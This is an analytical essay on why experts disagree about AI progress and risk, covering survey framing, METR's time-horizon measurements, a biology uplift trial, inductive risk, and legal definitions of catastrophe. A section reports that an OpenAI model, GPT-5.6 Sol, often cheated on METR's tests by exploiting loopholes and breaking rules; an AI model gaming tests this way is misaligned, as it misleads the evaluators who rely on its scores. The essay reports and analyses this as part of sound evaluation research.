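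This kind of question is easy to misreport. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the institute had presented one such answer as an ordinary probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario came closest to reality. That doesn't mean a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would see no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its report.

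People can interpret the same definition of AGI differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can perform "a wide range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Respondents who know the same systems can still disagree about how wide the range has to be. Some may also disagree about how well the systems perform, which is an empirical disagreement.

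Experts disagree about the future even when they answer the same question. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a question put to the institute's panel about whether, by 2040, AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. One quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. Solving a listed problem is a fairly clear event, so most of that spread is probably extrapolation disagreement.

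### Too fragile to cite?

A sceptic could conclude that nobody should cite such surveys. Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which researchers expected AI to match humans at every task came 19 years closer, but asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by at least 56 years in every round. The wording has even affected the direction of change. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task came two years closer, while the date for every occupation moved 26 years further away. An official who read only one of these results would have misunderstood what researchers as a group had concluded from six years of progress.

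But we know this only because AI Impacts varied the wording. A poll with a single wording would look more solid and be just as fragile. The gap itself is evidence that most researchers have no settled forecast beyond the next few decades, which is useful to a government that is considering whether to build a law around a date. Some findings also survive every change of wording. Both dates came closer in 2023 and again in 2024, and no wording of the extinction question in 2023 brought the median below 5%. (Wording is no help against the other problem, that worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.)

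On balance the reply seems right, provided that those citing the survey give both dates. Few do, and they usually headline the date for every task. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, admitted to "biasedly" leaving the "conceptually similar" full automation of labour out of the combined forecast. A report that separates types of disagreement could state that researchers gave 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, that the two goals are nearly the same, and that the difference comes from the question rather than from rival views of AI. A report that doesn't separate them would give a range of 2042 to 2098, which readers would take as a disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

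Surveying more people won't settle which date is closer to the truth. The 2023 round had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, and the two dates were still 69 years apart. Follow-up interviews would show what respondents meant, and structured exercises between experts who disagree can examine their reasons in more depth. Past forecasts can also be checked against what happened. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitical forecasting, did worse. This is some evidence against the later dates, but forecasters who underestimated progress over 18 months could still overestimate it over 18 years. Many forecasters now start instead from measured trends in what AI systems can do, which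 avoids the framing problem but requires them to decide how far to extrapolate those trends.

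## The time-horizon trend: what was measured and what is projected

The best known of these trends comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures each system's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. In METR's tests, the time horizon of leading systems has doubled every few months since 2019. People may disagree about the data, what counts as completing a task, how long the doubling will continue, or whether success in tests carries over to ordinary work.

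### From tasks to a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, though for some tasks METR has only an estimate. An AI system then attempts each task six times. Analysts fit an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the system's probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%.

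The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. The curve is symmetrical when each doubling of task length counts as an equal step, so if a system succeeds 80% of the time at 4 hours and 50% at 16 hours, the curve gives it a 20% chance at 64 hours, even if nobody has tested it on tasks that long.

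A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. AI agents usually finish several times faster. The system's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

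### Few long tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Results for the best systems are therefore imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three doublings above the bottom. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, and says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally.)

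The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent results by up to 20%.

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could establish the model's upper limit. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

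In a statistical re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading systems crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may be a poor guide to growth at longer task lengths.

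These are empirical disagreements, and METR can reduce them by timing more people on more long tasks, which it has begun to add. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November, and its title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes tasks far longer than the old ones and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

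### Whether a cheat completes the task

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Sol often exploited loopholes in the tests or broke their rules. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways, and R&D World reports the results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
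| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest of the three figures puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of them robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide and why excluding them isn't a neutral compromise.

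Two people who agree on what Sol did in every attempt can still disagree about which figure to use because they define "complete" differently. Chalmers's test of forbidding the word helps here. A company that wants working software gains nothing from a faked solution, so it would count cheating as failure. A safety researcher may want to know whether Sol could have done the task honestly, which a faked solution doesn't show. Testers could find out by closing the loophole and running the task again, so part of this seemingly conceptual disagreement is empirical. Whether the testers caught every cheat is also an empirical question.

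One team calculated Sol's time horizon as both 11 hours and 270 hours from the same test. Reporting the horizon as "11 to 270 hours" would wrongly suggest that experts had reached rival estimates of its ability.

### One year ahead

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have grown faster since 2024. In its January update, METR fitted the trend separately to three periods. If the horizon is 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every *d* days, it will be 16 × 2^(365/*d*) hours a year later.

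| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Projected horizon in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 58 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 110 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 275 hours |

All three doubling times describe the past, so a reader can accept all of them. Extrapolation begins when a forecaster applies one of them to the coming year. The choice changes the projected horizon in hours almost fivefold, but it has a smaller effect on when a given horizon is reached. The horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of work, around the end of February 2027 at the fastest rate and in February 2028 at the slowest. Both dates are too soon for a government that needs two years to pass a law.

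The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours was a lower bound for Mythos Preview. If its true horizon was 32 hours, every projection in the table doubles. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May, so nobody could have used those tasks to confirm any of the three projections.

A constant doubling time is an assumption. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It found no slowdown that would justify a curve with a ceiling. But the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the data can't show where a ceiling might be.

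### Where the UN panel's observation ends

In the executive summary of its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites one study's observation that the length of "certain software tasks" AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel then predicts that if "this rate of improvement continues", agents will soon complete "tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks".

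The "if" clearly marks the extrapolation. But the word "certain" is missing from the second sentence, so a reader could take the prediction to cover programmers' work in general. That reading also assumes that performance on tests transfers to jobs, which the "if" doesn't cover. Neither sentence gives a success rate.

The phrase "four to seven months" can also mislead, because it looks like a margin of error around a single rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months as the rate since 2019 and four months as a possible faster rate in 2024. Starting from 16 hours, they lead to about 52 and 128 hours after a year. A labelled version might read:

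In METR's software tests, the length of the tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months recently. The tests include few tasks longer than a working day. Researchers disagree about which rate will continue, if either does. Systems do worse on ordinary work than on such tests, and it is unclear how fast that gap is changing.

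It is only about a third longer than the panel's two sentences.

### From tests to ordinary work

METR chose tasks that a newcomer can understand from written instructions and a program can score. Most jobs also involve working with other people, interpreting incomplete instructions and knowing what colleagues have already tried. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when testers judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that mistakes in METR's tasks seldom have serious consequences, and concludes that the tests provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He also objects to the data, saying that the human testers were a small and biased sample.

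METR found similar exponential trends in other fields it examined, such as self-driving and computer use, although the time horizons there differed greatly. These trends make Witkin's conclusion look too strong, but they also come largely from benchmarks.

Records from inside AI companies are better evidence on transfer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied a lot with the kind of work, as agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

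Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By his comparison, METR's trend would imply task lengths 33 and 41 times as long for current models.

These gaps are hard to interpret for two reasons. Naam didn't have METR measurements for the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from a general index of AI ability. This makes one side of his comparison a projection. He also notes that an expert may do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If the full tenfold difference applied, it would shrink the gaps to a factor of three or four. The two sides would then differ largely in whose working speed they use to measure task length, which is a conceptual difference.

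Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or about 22 months at 131 days per doubling. If horizons on real work grow as fast as those in tests, they lag by only a couple of years. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real work grow much more slowly.

As a rough check, we can fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's figures for the two groups of tasks. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's own doubling times. The 80% horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes. However, the 80% figures lie far outside the two groups of tasks, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved. So Naam may be right about reliable performance but wrong about performance that succeeds half the time. Which of these matters depends on how serious a failure would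 be.

Newsroom America reports a similarly mixed result from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet the newest models came "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on work that is so hard to check.

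### Faster growth or slower

Those who expect faster growth argue mainly that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic says its models have accelerated its own progress, and METR spent 11 weeks inside the company investigating that claim. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The finding covers only abilities that are easy to measure. METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

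How much AI has contributed so far is an empirical question, but outsiders can't check the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think increased spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and an otherwise steady pace, but says this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

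The disagreement over whether the feedback will continue is about extrapolation. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. After one year the horizon is about 138 hours, compared with 110 if the doubling time stays at 131 days, a difference that could easily fall within METR's wide intervals. After two years it is about 3,400 hours, compared with 760. Zvi makes the same point in *Quickly, There's No Time* and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 or only if they don't. He reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has updated its timelines since METR's investigation. He puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the group's estimate.

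Recent forecasts based on the trend have underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Mythos Preview passed 15 hours by May. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but not against a later one.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace partly to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of a company's computing, it can no longer expand faster than the company's total computing power. The post still gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence.

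In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but, more basically, rejects human working time as a measure of difficulty. One payment-processing task took experts almost 24 hours on average, and he doubts that such a number describes what makes a task hard for AI. He also criticises people who used the graph to make claims about most "messy" mental work.

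| Argument | Made by | Dispute about |
|---|---|---|
| The recent acceleration may be an artefact | Lee | Data |
| AI already causes most of Anthropic's speed-up | METR | Data, mostly unpublished |
| Human time is the wrong measure of difficulty | Marcus | Definition |
| AI-assisted research will shorten the doubling time | Zvi, AI Futures Project | Extrapolation |
| Reinforcement learning can't keep expanding so fast | *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* | Extrapolation |
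| Test results greatly overstate performance on real work | Naam, Witkin | Transfer (empirical for current systems, extrapolation for later ones) |

Some of these arguments are compatible even though their conclusions conflict. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Zvi writes that Anthropic's speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam writes that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because Zvi is comparing the pace of research and Naam is comparing the length of tasks that agents complete reliably. They probably disagree about whether fast AI research requires reliable agents, or whether a company can run many agents that often fail and keep the results that pass a check.

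## Weapons uplift: how much evidence is enough to rule a danger out

The gap between test results and real work also affects judgments about weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A beginner using o3 may still fail in the laboratory, because they have to know what to ask and carry out the answer by hand. Researchers use *uplift* to mean the extra ability people gain from an AI system, usually compared with having only the internet.

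In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach" and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 that May, including filters that block a narrow class of dangerous requests.

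Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. Its policy requires stronger protection if a model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability, or if the company hasn't yet shown that the model is "sufficiently far below" that threshold. So missing evidence counts in favour of safeguards. If the policy had instead required proof of danger first, the same tests would have led to no new safeguards.

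To rule the danger out, a company has to decide how much help counts as "meaningful", which is a conceptual question. It also has to decide how small the remaining chance of such help must be, and that depends on values.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the question so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models, which included Opus 4, ran without their safety filters. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

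The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

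The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. It suggests that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. (The two ranges come from different calculations and only happen to have the same upper end.) The AI group also got further on tasks it didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step.

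The published range allows a rough estimate of how likely a larger effect is. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a chance of about 13% that AI at least doubles success on a typical task, and about 1% that it triples it. (The same curve gives 85% for any positive effect, close to the published figure.)

| Claim | Support in the trial |
|---|---|
| AI had no significant effect on completing the core tasks | Yes |
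| AI has no effect | No, the trial was too small to show this |
| AI helps at least a little on a typical task | Probably (85.5%) |
| AI doesn't double success on a typical task | Probably (about 87%) |
| AI doesn't triple success on a typical task | Almost certainly (about 99%) |

A company that counts only a tripling as "meaningful" could say the trial rules out meaningful uplift, at least for these models, tasks and users. If it sets the threshold at a doubling instead, it would have to decide whether 13% is small enough to ignore. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

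Going from stand-in tasks to real weapons adds uncertainty. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They were not very skilled at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Newer models may help more, and people may get better at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

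Bengio and colleagues, who wrote before these results came out, call the evidence on uplift mixed. Most of the earlier studies they cite found little or no effect, but one found that AI without safeguards substantially helped people with proxy tasks.

### The argument from inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking whether a drug contains a lethal dose of poison should demand stronger evidence than someone checking belt buckles for defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain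 reaction, and why they had considered that sure enough to set it off.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) recounts the four outcomes Hempel distinguished: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. A rule for accepting hypotheses has to balance the two kinds of mistake, and choosing the balance requires deciding how bad each mistake is. But Hempel denied that values are evidence. For example, a company's wish for its model to be safe is not evidence that the model is safe.

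Douglas extended the argument from the final verdict to the choices scientists make before reaching it. She used studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on some of the slides and settled those by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

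Classifying every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers and may leave regulation too weak, while classifying them all as cancer will raise false alarms and may make industry pay for unnecessary rules. If pathologists don't know which rats received dioxin, such errors should normally affect all groups alike. But these pathologists could recognise the slides from the higher doses by other liver damage, and most of the borderline growths were on those slides. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse.

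She makes the same point about choosing a significance level and about whether dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. The Red Book committee had faced the same problem with its dose-response curves.

The uplift trial involved similar choices. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The *P* value was 0.059, just above the conventional limit of 0.05 for a "significant" result. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). Hong and colleagues report both results. An assessor with room for only one result would have to choose between "no significant effect" and "significant effect" for the same task in the same trial.

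### Where to draw the line

A simple choice makes the argument exact. Suppose a model is either dangerous or not, and a company either adds safeguards or doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm (adding safeguards to a harmless model) and *M* the loss from a miss (releasing a dangerous model without safeguards). Correct decisions cause no loss.

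If the company adds safeguards, it makes a mistake only if the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it adds none, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Safeguards are the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A company should treat the danger as present when its probability exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a missed danger. If missing the danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

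Suppose two assessors have read the same studies and both put the probability at 20%. The first thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The second gives more weight to patients who would wait longer for a treatment if safeguards blocked legitimate medical research, and thinks a miss is only twice as bad.

| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 20% | 20% |
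| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a miss | 9 | 2 |
| Threshold | 10% | 33% |
| Expected cost with safeguards | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost without safeguards | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Finding | "We can't rule the danger out" | "We found no meaningful danger" |

An official who saw only the last row would assume that the assessors disagreed about biology, and might pay for another trial. If the trial moved both assessors' estimates to 5%, they would both report no danger, and if it moved them to 50%, they would both report a danger. Either result could appear to settle the matter, but the assessors would still disagree about values, and their findings could conflict again on the next model. As long as both estimates stay between 10% and 33%, more data will not make their findings agree.

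The rough 13% figure for a doubling of success also falls in that range. If "danger" meant doubling success on tasks like those in the trial, the first assessor would treat the danger as present and the second would not.

The harm from each kind of error depends on facts as well as values, since an assessor must predict how many people an attack would kill. It can also change. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold, and an unnecessary precaution does less harm if the company can withdraw it. Halving the harm from a false alarm, from 1 to 0.5, would lower the first assessor's threshold from 10% to about 5%.

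For very large harms, the formula sets the threshold so low that no affordable trial could show the probability is below it. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%, and a trial with 153 people can't show that a probability is that low. An assessor with those values would nearly always report that the danger can't be ruled out. If the assessor doesn't state the threshold, a sceptic can fairly object that this finding carries little information about the model.

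### Leaving the verdict to others

Another response is for scientists to avoid verdicts. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, questioned the common idea that people who have a child vaccinated against polio must accept the vaccine's safety as certain. They may just consider it probable enough to act on. On this view, a scientist should report the probability, and the decision-maker should weigh the consequences. Both assessors in the example would then report 20% and would not seem to disagree. A health ministry and a defence ministry could use the same figure with different thresholds.

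The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended value-free findings in a similar way, using the IPCC as his example. He argues that scientists who can't give a reliable probability can state a range, or weaken a claim until hardly anyone could reasonably doubt it. For instance, "AI doesn't help novices" is open to doubt, but scientists can safely say that one trial with mid-2025 models found no significant difference and could not rule out a doubling.

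Rudner had anticipated part of this. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which could also be a mistake with consequences. This is correct, but such an error often makes little difference. If the right figure were 22%, both assessors would still make the same decisions. The error matters near a threshold, because an official who acts at 10% will treat a report of 9% very differently from one of 11%.

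In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends Rudner's conclusion on the basis of how advisers have to report their opinions. Suppose an adviser's opinion is "somewhere between 5% and 15%", but the official form has room for only one number. The adviser could write 5, 10 or 15, and the choice may decide whether the government acts. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC also has to "translate" its claims.

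Wider formats would solve much of this problem, since the adviser could report the range. Douglas's argument is harder to answer because it concerns choices that officials may never see. Hong and colleagues left themselves less room for convenient choices by registering their main measure before the work began and their analysis plan before they knew which group was which. They also ran the pooled analysis with several statistical models and got broadly similar results. But they couldn't rerun the trial with skilled biologists instead of students, or with participants who had practised using AI for a year. The participants and training were also choices, and researchers trying to avoid missing a danger might have chosen more capable people.

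The defence therefore seems right about the last step. An assessor who can give a probability or a range should do so, because officials can then apply their own threshold. But the number may still depend on value judgements. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, treats value-freedom as an ideal that scientists should follow "as much as possible", which is easier to defend than a claim that they achieve it.

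Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers state values as separate premises without endorsing them. An adviser on AI could write that the probability of meaningful uplift is about 20%, which justifies safeguards for anyone who considers a miss more than four times as bad as a false alarm. (At a ratio of four, the threshold for safeguards is exactly 20%.) A parliament could then debate the ratio without needing to understand the laboratory work.

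### Margins of safety in AI testing

Work on AI evaluation applies similar reasoning under other names. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers how developers could argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Its example is GPT-2, a 2019 model that is unlikely to cause one. Even for GPT-2, it is hard to rule out that later additions will make the model dangerous, so the paper argues that developers should demonstrate a large margin of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar practice. Because developers can't test constantly, they set a buffer, measured in computing power or months, and act when test results show that a model is within that distance of the dangerous level.

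Choosing the size of the buffer requires a value judgment. A developer with a six-month buffer will add safeguards to more harmless models than one with a two-month buffer, but will be unprepared for a sudden improvement less often. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" leaves the same choice open.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that setting a threshold for acceptable risk involves difficult trade-offs between values. It recommends that thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. It also warns that a threshold may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

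The formula shows how strong that incentive could be. A company bears all the harm from a false alarm, in lost customers and slower products, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If a miss harms society nine times as much as a false alarm and the company would bear only a ninth of that harm, the company's threshold is 50% and society's is 10%. In 2025 the companies acted more cautiously than this simple calculation suggests, perhaps because they cared about the harm or feared for their reputations. Even if a regulator set the threshold at 10%, it would still depend on the company's estimate of the probability. A company that believed the probability was 20% but didn't want safeguards could report 8%, and the regulator would need independent tests to find out.

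## "Catastrophic", "severe" and "safe" in laws and safety reports

A regulator who tells companies to act at a 10% probability also has to specify which harm has that probability. Laws and company policies usually do this with a word such as "catastrophic" or "severe", and most now attach a number of deaths and a dollar amount to the word. The largest number of deaths used is 20,000 times the smallest.

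### One attack, six documents

Suppose an AI agent, running without human supervision, attacks the computers that control a regional power grid in winter. Forty people die, nobody else is seriously hurt, and the attack destroys equipment and data worth $2 billion.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.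 The grid attack qualifies because it is an unsupervised cyberattack that causes enough property damage, though the deaths alone are too few to meet the casualty threshold. Eleven serious injuries in addition to the deaths would have met that threshold too. The developer would have 15 days to report the attack to the state's emergency office.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same numbers and the same three kinds of incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

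The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The grid attack falls far short of both. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with the new laws, includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage among the risks of severe harm. The same attack therefore counts as severe harm in one OpenAI document but not in the other. The company acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, but an official who reads only that a model "caused no severe harm" would need to ask which document the writer meant.

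The most demanding numbers come from a survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It asked 272 experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each AI risk they knew about. Forty deaths count as "substantial" harm and $2 billion counts as "severe".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary's examples range from fraud to biotechnology, but it gives no number or definition for "catastrophic", so nobody could use it to classify the attack.

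| Document | Term | People | Money | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes, by cost |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, ignoring falls in share value | Yes, by cost |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | No |
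| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property | Yes, by cost |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | No |
| UN panel, executive summary | Catastrophic outcomes | No number | No number | Unclear |

"Catastrophic" doesn't consistently mean worse than "severe" across documents. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, "catastrophic risk" meant possible damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company later used the same figure for "severe harm". On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, "severe" covers damage only up to $10 billion.

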